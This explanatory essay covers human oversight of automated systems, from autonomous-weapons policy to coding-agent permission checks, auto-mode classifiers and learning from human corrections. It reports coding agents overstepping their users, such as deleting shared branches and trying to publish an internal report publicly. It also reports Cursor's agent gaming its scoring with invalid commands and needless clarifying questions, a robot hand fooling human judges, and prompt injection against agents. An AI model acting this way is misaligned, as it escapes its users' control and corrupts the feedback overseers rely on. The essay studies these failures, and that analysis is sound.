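The difference between what the policy permits and what people think it permits mattered in a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current systems were not reliable enough for such weapons. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Anthropic sued (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). American policy does not prohibit fully autonomous weapons, so Anthropic was asking for a stricter rule than the government's.

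In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The Congressional Research Service had written in April that the requirement for human judgment does not mean a human must be in the loop. The official's statement is true only if "in the loop" includes a commander who launched the weapon hours earlier and does not approve each shot.

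Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, considers the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" a critical gap that an update could close. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to ask how the Pentagon would protect civilians in countries that host American forces. Michael Horowitz, the automation-bias researcher, who had worked on the directive as a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that Trump's memorandum contained more continuity than change.

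The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the main requirements into law, where the Pentagon could not rewrite them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the committee's draft of the annual defence bill. Weapons would need a way for operators to supervise them, a way to intervene or end an engagement, and a fail-safe for returning to manual control. The military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central repository of failures and near misses. AI could not decide to launch a nuclear weapon, though the draft does not ban its use in choosing nuclear targets.

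The committee voted 18 to 9 to send the bill to the full Senate. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the provision would effectively override Trump's order if it became law. NOTUS notes that the bill does not specify what human judgment would involve. The record-keeping may matter more than the definition. After the Minab strike, the public had to rely on anonymous officials to learn how much Maven had contributed. A compulsory record of how a system selected a target would at least give investigators something to check.

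International negotiators could not even agree to make binding rules. At talks in Geneva in March, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control or judgment throughout a weapon's life, according to the Lieber Institute article. The American delegation rejected the words "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

In November, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban on autonomous weapons, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so a few objectors can block a large majority. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, says that delegates settled for drafting an instrument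 that may carry no legal obligations. It attributes the outcome to Russia, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attribute it to both Russian and American opposition.

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, also discussed AI that month, in Shenzhen. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) quotes China's account, which was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", the phrase that American diplomats had refused in Geneva.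 "Involved" is much weaker than "under human control", since even the analyst who wrote the original database entry for the Minab site was involved in the strike on the school.

Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower and clearer understanding in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The responsibility gap and dignity

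Many of these rules reflect a worry that if a machine decides, nobody will be responsible for the result. The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) called this the responsibility gap. People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. A machine that keeps learning while in use may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen. Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame either of them, and the machine itself cannot be held responsible.

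In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have made clear that they want to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it would sometimes choose badly, and the commander who sent it did not choose these targets. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

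Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) replied that a death can be nobody's fault without anyone having acted wrongly. Engineers who build a bridge to a proper safety standard are not to blame if a freak storm brings it down. Similarly, a government could set a tolerable failure rate for a weapon and hold people responsible for choosing that rate and meeting it. That seems right but incomplete, because civilians near a battlefield have no say in what rate the attacker considers tolerable, whereas people who cross a bridge can usually vote for the government that regulates it.

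The accidents so far do not fit Matthias's description well. Uber knew that its test drivers used their phones, and the Patriot criteria that matched a Tornado were not an unforeseeable product of machine learning. In both cases people could have foreseen the danger, but responsibility was spread among so many that most faced no consequences. Requiring one more person to approve the action would do little to change that. It would put that person's name on record, and if they had no real control, it would create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

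Dignity is a separate reason to require a person. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that a human being should make any decision to take a life and bear the moral weight of it. Dignity also helps to explain why the GDPR lets people give their side. Someone who missed loan payments during an illness may want to explain that to a person, even if the decision stays the same.

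But it is hard to see how a bombing victim benefits from an officer having thought about the strike, especially for only 20 seconds. If machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers, requiring a human decision would also lead to more civilian deaths. The Congressional Research Service notes that the American government has argued since 2018 that automated targeting can reduce civilian casualties. Those who object on grounds of dignity can reply that some ways of killing are wrong regardless of the total number of deaths, so error rates cannot settle the disagreement.

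### Meaningful human control

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on British weapons. By 2014 the phrase was a central theme of the UN talks, but it still has no agreed definition.

The best-known attempt at one is in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if it comes from their own way of deciding and that way of deciding responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this theory into two conditions for a system made up of people and machines.

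Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. Uber's test car failed this condition in Tempe. Its makers presumably wanted it to avoid pedestrians, but its software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The other condition, tracing, is that what the system does can be traced back to at least one designer or user who understands its abilities and effects and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible. Rafaela Vasquez could have foreseen being blamed for a crash, but she had no way of knowing when the software was delaying braking. The engineers who chose that delay understood it, but they may never have expected to be held responsible for a death.

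Under this definition, a person's approval is neither necessary for control nor enough to establish it. The F-16's ground-collision system arguably meets both conditions, even though it takes control without asking the pilot. It follows priorities that pilots share, since it intervenes only when a crash is imminent, and the people who built it and fly with it know what it does. The Israeli officer who described approving Lavender's targets in 20 seconds had to approve every one, but could hardly respond to any fact that might have saved someone.

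This makes the idea more useful to designers than to courts. A judge can check whether someone pressed a button, but would struggle to decide whether a system responds to the right moral reasons, or whose reasons those should be when a commander and a nearby villager would disagree. Liu and Xu also acknowledge that the idea's unclear scope makes it hard to use directly in legislation.

### The case against relying on overseers

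Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee the software governments use. Some restrict fully automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Others protect officials' discretion to depart from the software's advice, or require their involvement to be "meaningful". Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. People accept bad advice, reject good advice, and can add their own biases.

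An overseer who improves the decisions of an inaccurate machine can worsen those of a more accurate one. Let *e* be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the overseer corrects, and *w* the share of right answers that the overseer wrongly changes. The share of wrong decisions after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*. An overseer who corrects 60% of errors and wrongly changes 4% of right answers will reduce a 20% error rate to 11.2%, but will raise a 5% error rate to 5.8%.

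Green's more serious charge is that oversight rules help governments adopt software they should not use. An agency might find it hard to defend a flawed system that decided alone, but it can defend the same system by pointing out that an official has the final say. The official can also take the blame if something goes wrong.

Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending by a method its maker keeps secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using such scores as long as the score did not determine the sentence and came with a written warning about its limits. The court accepted the secrecy because judges kept their discretion, but a judge who does not know how the program weighs each factor would find it difficult to tell when a score is wrong.

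In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers often assume that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both, when it can just as easily combine their weaknesses. Laws also seldom state what the person is for. Crootof and her colleagues identify nine possible roles, including correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, giving reasons for a decision, protecting dignity, accepting liability and slowing the process down.

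These roles call for different people and working conditions. Someone who corrects errors needs expertise, independent information and time. Someone who slows the process down needs only the power to delay it, and someone who accepts liability may need only insurance. If a law requires only "human oversight", an agency can appoint someone suited to the role that is cheapest to fill and claim to have filled them all.

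In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested one of the hopes behind the AI Act, that overseers will correct discrimination. In their experiment, 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an ordinary AI system that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system's advice, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Those with the fair system made less gender-biased choices, although their own prejudices still had some effect. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system.

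The result is strong evidence against relying on individual reviewers to correct bias, but their task was also almost impossible. Discrimination often shows up only in a pattern of decisions. If a lending program wrongly rejects 12% of creditworthy women and 8% of creditworthy men, a loan officer who reviews 25 of each will on average see three women and two men wrongly rejected, which could easily be chance. Across 10,000 of each, the figures are 1,200 and 800, and the disparity is clear to anyone who counts them.

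### Oversight by institutions and proof in advance

Whoever does that counting usually works away from individual cases. For this reason, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into layers. A radiologist might correct a single report in real time, a developer might look for falling accuracy across thousands of reports, and a compliance officer might demand that the hospital retrain the system. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

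Green does not want to remove people from decisions either. He proposes that before adopting a system, an agency should have to show that software is suitable for the decision at all and that evidence supports the kind of human oversight it plans. The public and its representatives would review this justification and could reject the system. The burden of proof would shift from the official who has to catch each mistake to the agency that wants to use the software.

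The MASAI breast-screening trial comes close to the evidence he has in mind, because it tested radiologists and software together, as a clinic would use them. Few agencies could afford a trial of that size, but an agency could more cheaply mix cases with known answers into an ordinary week's work, some with deliberately wrong recommendations. It could then count how many wrong recommendations its staff correct and how many right ones they change to wrong answers. Those counts would give *c* and *w*. The staff would probably be more careful if they knew a test was under way, so the agency should not announce the week.

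Such a test measures only whether reviewers correct errors. If the purpose of human review is to let a benefits claimant be heard, the agency should ask whether the reviewer listened and had the power to act on what the claimant said. That purpose could justify keeping a reviewer who does not improve accuracy, as long as the agency does not present the reviewer as a safeguard against mistakes.

Existing rules contain parts of this approach. Before the American military fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, officials must verify that both its controls and the crew's training have been shown to allow appropriate human judgment. This requirement does not apply to defensive systems that are exempt from the review. A law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to report any waiver of the reviews to Congress. The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk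 system "effectively", but in most cases the company that makes the system assesses its own compliance.

Institutions can fail in the same ways as individual overseers. At Minab there were several layers of review, but according to CNN's sources, senior commanders bypassed the platform's warnings because they were in a hurry. An institution's check works only if someone there has the time, information and standing to refuse. The Senate's defence bill would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as intended under realistic conditions, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

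## Coding agents: what people approve and what they let run

In 2026 Anthropic paid for a test in which dangerous commands were planted among those a coding agent asked people to approve. People caught about one in seven of the planted commands.

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools on a programmer's computer to open files, run programs and send data over a network. To fix a fault in a website, it reads the files and error messages, forms a plan, chooses a command, runs it and reads the result, which becomes its next observation. It may repeat this loop dozens of times before it reports back. Much of the public data on how people supervise such agents comes from Anthropic and concerns its own product, Claude Code. Anthropic says Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

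### Four places to put a person

A person can hold authority at four points in this loop, and a programmer can use several of them at once.

| What the person controls | What the person sees | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Each command | One command, often without its context | The command does not run |
| Each plan | An outline of the intended steps | The agent does not start |
| The final change | The edited files | The change does not join the shared code |
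| A stop button | Whatever the person happens to be watching | The agent carries on |

The first three put a human in the loop, and the stop button puts one on the loop. Reviewing the final change gives less control than it seems to, because the agent has already run every command that led to it. A reviewer can keep bad code out of the shared project by rejecting the change, but the list of edited files won't show that the agent deleted a database.

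Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe a similar range through five roles for the user. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent when needed. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives expertise or preferences to an agent that leads the work. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. An observer only watches, but has an emergency stop. One person can hold two of these roles in the same task, for instance by collaborating on the plan and then only observing while the agent runs commands.

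### What people approve

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

Many users had set the agent to act without asking them. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Almost half of command-line users had written a standing rule to allow certain commands, often one broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

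Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how these habits develop. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions they did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns against 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.)

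Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each action in advance (in the loop) to watching and stepping in (on the loop). That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These reasons don't suggest that people were mainly watching for danger.

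The agent also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in about 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to seek approval before an action in 11%. These stops are a form of deferral, but Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

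### What a 97% approval rate can mean

An approval rate doesn't show whether a programmer is reading the requests. Suppose one request in 100 is dangerous. A careful programmer who rejects every dangerous request and 2% of the harmless ones approves about 97% of all requests. So does a programmer who rejects 3% at random without reading them. Over 10,000 requests, the careful programmer approves none of the 100 dangerous ones, while the other approves about 97. A model retrained on their approvals would give both programmers' decisions equal weight.

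Measuring how often people catch dangerous requests requires knowing which requests are dangerous. In an Anthropic test, a research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job in an artificial environment. Partway through, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. A program Anthropic had built to screen commands blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%.

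Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though people who click quickly also get through more requests, so the later figure may partly reflect a different mix of people. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and someone working on an employer's database would probably take more care. But to match the program, that person would have to be more than six times as likely as the testers to refuse a dangerous command.

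The program missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Requiring a person's approval as well as the program's would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, which is also needed to judge them as reviewers.

### The deleted branches

Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which agents went further than their users intended. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program, kept either locally on a programmer's own machine or remotely on a server the team shares. The agent listed the remote branches, picked those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local branches.

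The agent's list was correct, but at the orientation stage the agent took "old branches" to include the shared ones. The user could have prevented this most easily by naming the branches, and the agent could have asked which ones the user meant.

A permission request at the decision stage would have given the user one more chance to stop the command, but not a very good one. If the command contains only a pattern, the user has to work out which branches match it. Anthropic doesn't say whether the user saw such a request. A stop button would have been little use against a command that finishes in seconds. A review of the final change would probably have found nothing, because tidying branches doesn't alter any code.

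The most reliable protection would have been for whoever ran the server, someone outside the loop, to set it to refuse deletions from the agent's account. The severity of the damage depended on whether a colleague still had a copy of a deleted branch, because the branch would be easy to restore from a copy but the work would otherwise be lost.

### A program that approves commands

Anthropic's remedy is auto mode, which became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team subscriptions in August 2026. Actions that only read or search files go ahead, as do edits inside the project folder, which people can review and undo later. Most other actions, including commands, go to a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks them. The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length about anything it flagged. If it blocks three actions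 in a row or 20 in a session, the person makes the decisions again.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence it to make a bad decision. Hiding explanations might also help human reviewers, because explanations without feedback seemed to make people worse at judging an AI's answers.

In a test on 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, it let through 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed change as permission to overwrite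 the code's shared history. Anthropic says auto mode would block the deletion of the branches, but the instruction that led to the deletion was vague in much the same way.

The evidence from ordinary use is weaker. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. It found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users could choose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

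A misunderstanding caused the loss of the branches, but attackers can also target an agent. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan (2025) point out in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* that an adversary may have written what an agent observes. Agents read web pages, documents and code by strangers, any of which may contain instructions meant for the agent, and a language model cannot reliably distinguish material it should read from instructions it should follow. A person who approves each command may not notice the attack, because the resulting command can look ordinary.

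Anthropic scans what the agent reads and adds a warning to anything suspicious. It also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeded against those models with auto mode off, so the result is good evidence that the models resist attacks and very little evidence that auto mode helps. The attacks were also tuned to an older model.

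In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it. He wants more independent confirmation of the results on attacks, and he prefers to run agents where they can't reach any data or tools that could do harm.

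### How much authority has moved

The Decoder reports that AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024 and has since reached 75%, with human developers reviewing it afterwards. That figure doesn't measure who decides what the code should do. In October 2026, Google DeepMind said that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating parts of AI research while people remained involved, with no significant acceleration overall.

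People now spend more of their effort reviewing the final change. Lee Boonstra (2026), a Google engineer, writes that the bottleneck in her team has shifted from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. She noticed this after days of work with an agent produced one enormous change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code itself and that, by the team's account, nobody fully understands the program. One proposed change went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. Reviewers who don't understand the whole program have to approve changes based on an understanding that others assembled, much as the commander in the Minab case did with a target.

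In AI research, agents have also begun to choose what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended research problems. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while the same coding agent did the programming for all of them. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each problem, so it needed less than half the computing to reach the same score. The size of the lead is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The best expert may also have been the best of only two or three people, since 24 experts were spread over eight problems. The model's runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' did.

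TasteVal gave models the problems to work on, and choosing a problem seems to be harder for them. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. In a test Anthropic reported in August, models compared 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. They agreed with experienced researchers about which proposal was better 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing.

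Companies have started handing over some of these choices anyway. Agents at Google DeepMind control an undisclosed part of the lab's computing budget and decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model, according to *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models. People there still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

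This division makes some sense even if the agents' judgement is uneven. A badly chosen experiment wastes computing time, but the lab can run a better one the next day. The lab can't recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

### Asking only about what cannot be undone

In *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026) propose a similar test for companies in general, dividing authority partly by how routine a task is and how forgiving its consequences are. A factory that inspects the paint on car parts can leave the decision to a machine, because it has thousands of past examples and mistakes do little harm. Deciding where to build the next factory is neither routine nor forgiving, so people should stay closely involved. Marx and colleagues would also have people take back some routine work now and then, so that they keep the skill to step in.

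Asking people to approve only irreversible actions looks promising for coding agents because such actions are rare. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a programmer whose agent took 500 actions in a day would get about four requests instead of 500. The testers refused fewer dangerous commands as requests piled up, so each needless request probably leaves people less attention for the rare important one. Nobody has shown that people would read four requests a day properly, and even early on the testers refused only 17% of dangerous commands. The best reason to hope they would is that users do reject plans, which come less often and are easier to understand.

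The sorting has to take account of the situation as well as the command. Discarding recent edits is harmless if the programmer has saved them elsewhere, so auto mode checks for unsaved work first. It also checks whether the destination of an upload is public or private. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The upload would not have deleted or damaged anything, but nobody can make a published report secret again. (Auto mode blocked it.)

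Someone also has to notice a mistake before they can undo it. A programmer can reverse a faulty edit to a billing program in a minute, but that won't undo the wrong invoices sent in the six months before anyone noticed the error.

Organisations can make more actions reversible. If the server had kept deleted branches for 30 days, the accident would have been only a nuisance. Organisations can also withhold the access needed for the most harmful actions. An agent without the password to a customer database can't delete it, even if a tired programmer approves the deletion. Such restrictions take upkeep, however. Anthropic describes isolated environments for agents as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new thing the agent needs to use.

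## Learning from human corrections

When a programmer refuses a coding agent's command, the company that makes the agent can store the refusal and train the next version on it, which changes what the agent proposes to other users. Preece and colleagues drew this feedback as an arrow from the action back to the training data. Whether the agent improves depends on how developers collect the refusals and whether the programmers were right to refuse.

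### Why copying goes wrong

The simplest way for a machine to learn from a person is to copy them. Developers record what an expert did in each situation and train a model to do the same. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, tried this with a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space. A person drove the laps, and a program learned to steer from the image on the screen. Training on more of the person's laps did not make the program fall off the track less often. The laps were nearly all alike, so the program learned very little from them about recovering from a mistake.

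Suppose a robot picks the wrong action in 1% of the situations an expert would meet, and its task takes 100 steps. If it recovered immediately from every mistake, it would average about one mistake per task. But a mistake can put it in a situation the expert never met, where it has no examples to copy. If it got every step wrong from its first mistake onwards, it would average about 37 wrong steps per task.

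A learner that only copies the expert makes at most *T*²*ε* more mistakes than the expert, where *T* is the number of steps and *ε* is the learner's error rate in the expert's situations. The square appears because doubling the length of a task doubles both the chances of a first mistake and the number of steps that mistake can spoil. Here the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which guarantees nothing because the task has only 100 steps.

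### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the expert's advice in the situations that the program's own mistakes lead to:

1. The expert performs the task, and the program trains on the record.
2. The program performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. For each situation the program reached, the expert gives the action it should have taken.
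4. Developers add these answers to all the earlier examples.
5. The program trains again on the whole pool and returns to step 2.

After several rounds, the developers keep the version that performs best in testing. They can also let the expert control some steps in early rounds, so that the pool does not fill with hopeless situations.

In the kart game, the program almost never fell off after five rounds and never fell off after 15. The researchers also tried *Super Mario Bros.*, with a planning program as the expert. A program that only copied the expert often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from further away and so never showed how to get free. The program trained with DAgger also got stuck in the early rounds, but it learned to get free because its training data then included the expert's answers for those moments.

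DAgger's bound on the extra cost is *uTε* plus a constant, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes every later step. When the expert can recover at once, *u* is about 1, so the bound for the 100-step task is about 1 plus the constant, compared with 100 for copying.

That comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage. DAgger's *ε* is the error rate in the situations the program gets itself into, which may be harder than those the expert encounters, and the guarantee needs a number of rounds that grows with the length of the task. Even an expert can't undo some mistakes, such as a robot dropping a glass. In those cases *u* can be as large as *T*, which makes DAgger's bound no better than the bound for copying.

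### Taking over only when needed

DAgger requires the expert to give an answer in every situation, which is a lot of work. Many robot developers therefore use a "human-gated" version, in which a person watches the robot and takes control when it is about to fail. The person is on the loop, and each intervention also produces training data. *DeMaVLA* (2026), which describes a clothes-folding robot, records corrections only while the person is in control. Takeovers become rarer as the robot improves, so their frequency can show whether more teaching is worthwhile. This works only if the person stays alert, because a bored person also takes over less often.

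Handing control from a robot to a human operator needs careful engineering. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), the system stores the last five seconds of a robot hand's movements, and the operator can choose where in that window to start the correction. A display helps the operator match the robot's pose, and control then shifts to the operator gradually over two seconds so that the hand does not jerk.

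Developers also have to decide which parts of a recording the robot should learn from. *RePO-VLA* (2026) warns against treating the moves leading up to a failure as expert examples. Otherwise, a robot that fumbles a towel and succeeds only because someone steps in may learn the fumble as part of the task.

In other systems, the robot defers to a person by asking for help when it detects signs of failure. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) treats when to ask as a choice about what data to collect. If the robot asks too early, the expert will mostly demonstrate things the robot can already do, and if it asks too late, the expert may be unable to prevent the failure. The system adjusts its threshold for asking based on what experts did in earlier takeovers.

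### Choosing between two outputs

People can often judge a performance they could not demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which was better. The training required about 900 answers, which took people less than an hour to give.

A separate model turns the answers into scores. Training adjusts the scores *r* so that the probability of a person preferring clip A to clip B is

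1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

When two options have equal scores, the person has a 50% chance of preferring either one, and a two-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring option to 88%. The robot then practises behaviour that earns high scores. Developers have since used the same method to train chatbots. A later method, direct preference optimisation, trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate scoring model. The scores are in effect a guess at what the person wants, and the problem of guessing this comes up again in the off-switch game.

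When a person compares two outputs, the comparison records only which one looked better. In one of OpenAI's tests, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Instead, it learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the people judging it.

### Code that people accept or ignore

The code editor Cursor suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Users' responses show Cursor which suggestions they find useful, without it having to ask them. The model behind this feature handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company began retraining the model in 2025 on what users accepted and rejected.

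In a simplified version of Cursor's scheme, the model gains 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one, and gets zero for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. Training therefore pushes the model to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor can release a new version and collect the data for the next one within two hours.

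The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted only about 1% more suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Most of the benefit was fewer useless interruptions. Programmers may well value that, but these results do not show that the model had become much better at writing code.

A rejection can mean several things. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source rebuild of Cursor's method that records a rejection if the user has not pressed Tab to accept a suggestion within ten seconds. It therefore records a rejection even when a programmer has only looked away to answer the phone. An acceptance doesn't prove that the suggestion was right either, because the programmer may delete the code an hour later.

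Cursor's later system for its coding agent, Composer, uses feedback that is harder to misread. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the system can produce a new version of the agent every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are modest, but they could accumulate if the process repeats several times a day.

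The agent also learned bad habits from flaws in the scoring. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the agent had issued an invalid tool command, so the agent began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. In another case, the agent received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. To an observer, those questions would have looked like sensible deferral, but the number of edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the scoring.

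Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each attempt to fool them becomes a kind of bug report. That is true of faults that users notice, but they won't complain about a security hole that hasn't been discovered.

### Robots that learn from takeovers and from practice

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trains robots on human takeovers together with the robots' own attempts. In *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), people label each attempt a success or a failure, and a separate model learns to predict how far the robot is from finishing. Actions that go sufficiently better than this model predicted get a "positive" label, and the rest get a "negative" one. The robot trains on actions with both labels and is then instructed to produce positive ones. Everything a person does during a takeover is automatically labeled positive.

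For assembling cardboard boxes, the company collected 600 attempts by the robots alone and 360 with takeovers in each of two rounds. The robots finished fewer boxes per hour after the first round, but after the second they finished twice as many as at the start. On varied laundry and espresso-making, output more than doubled and failures fell by about half.

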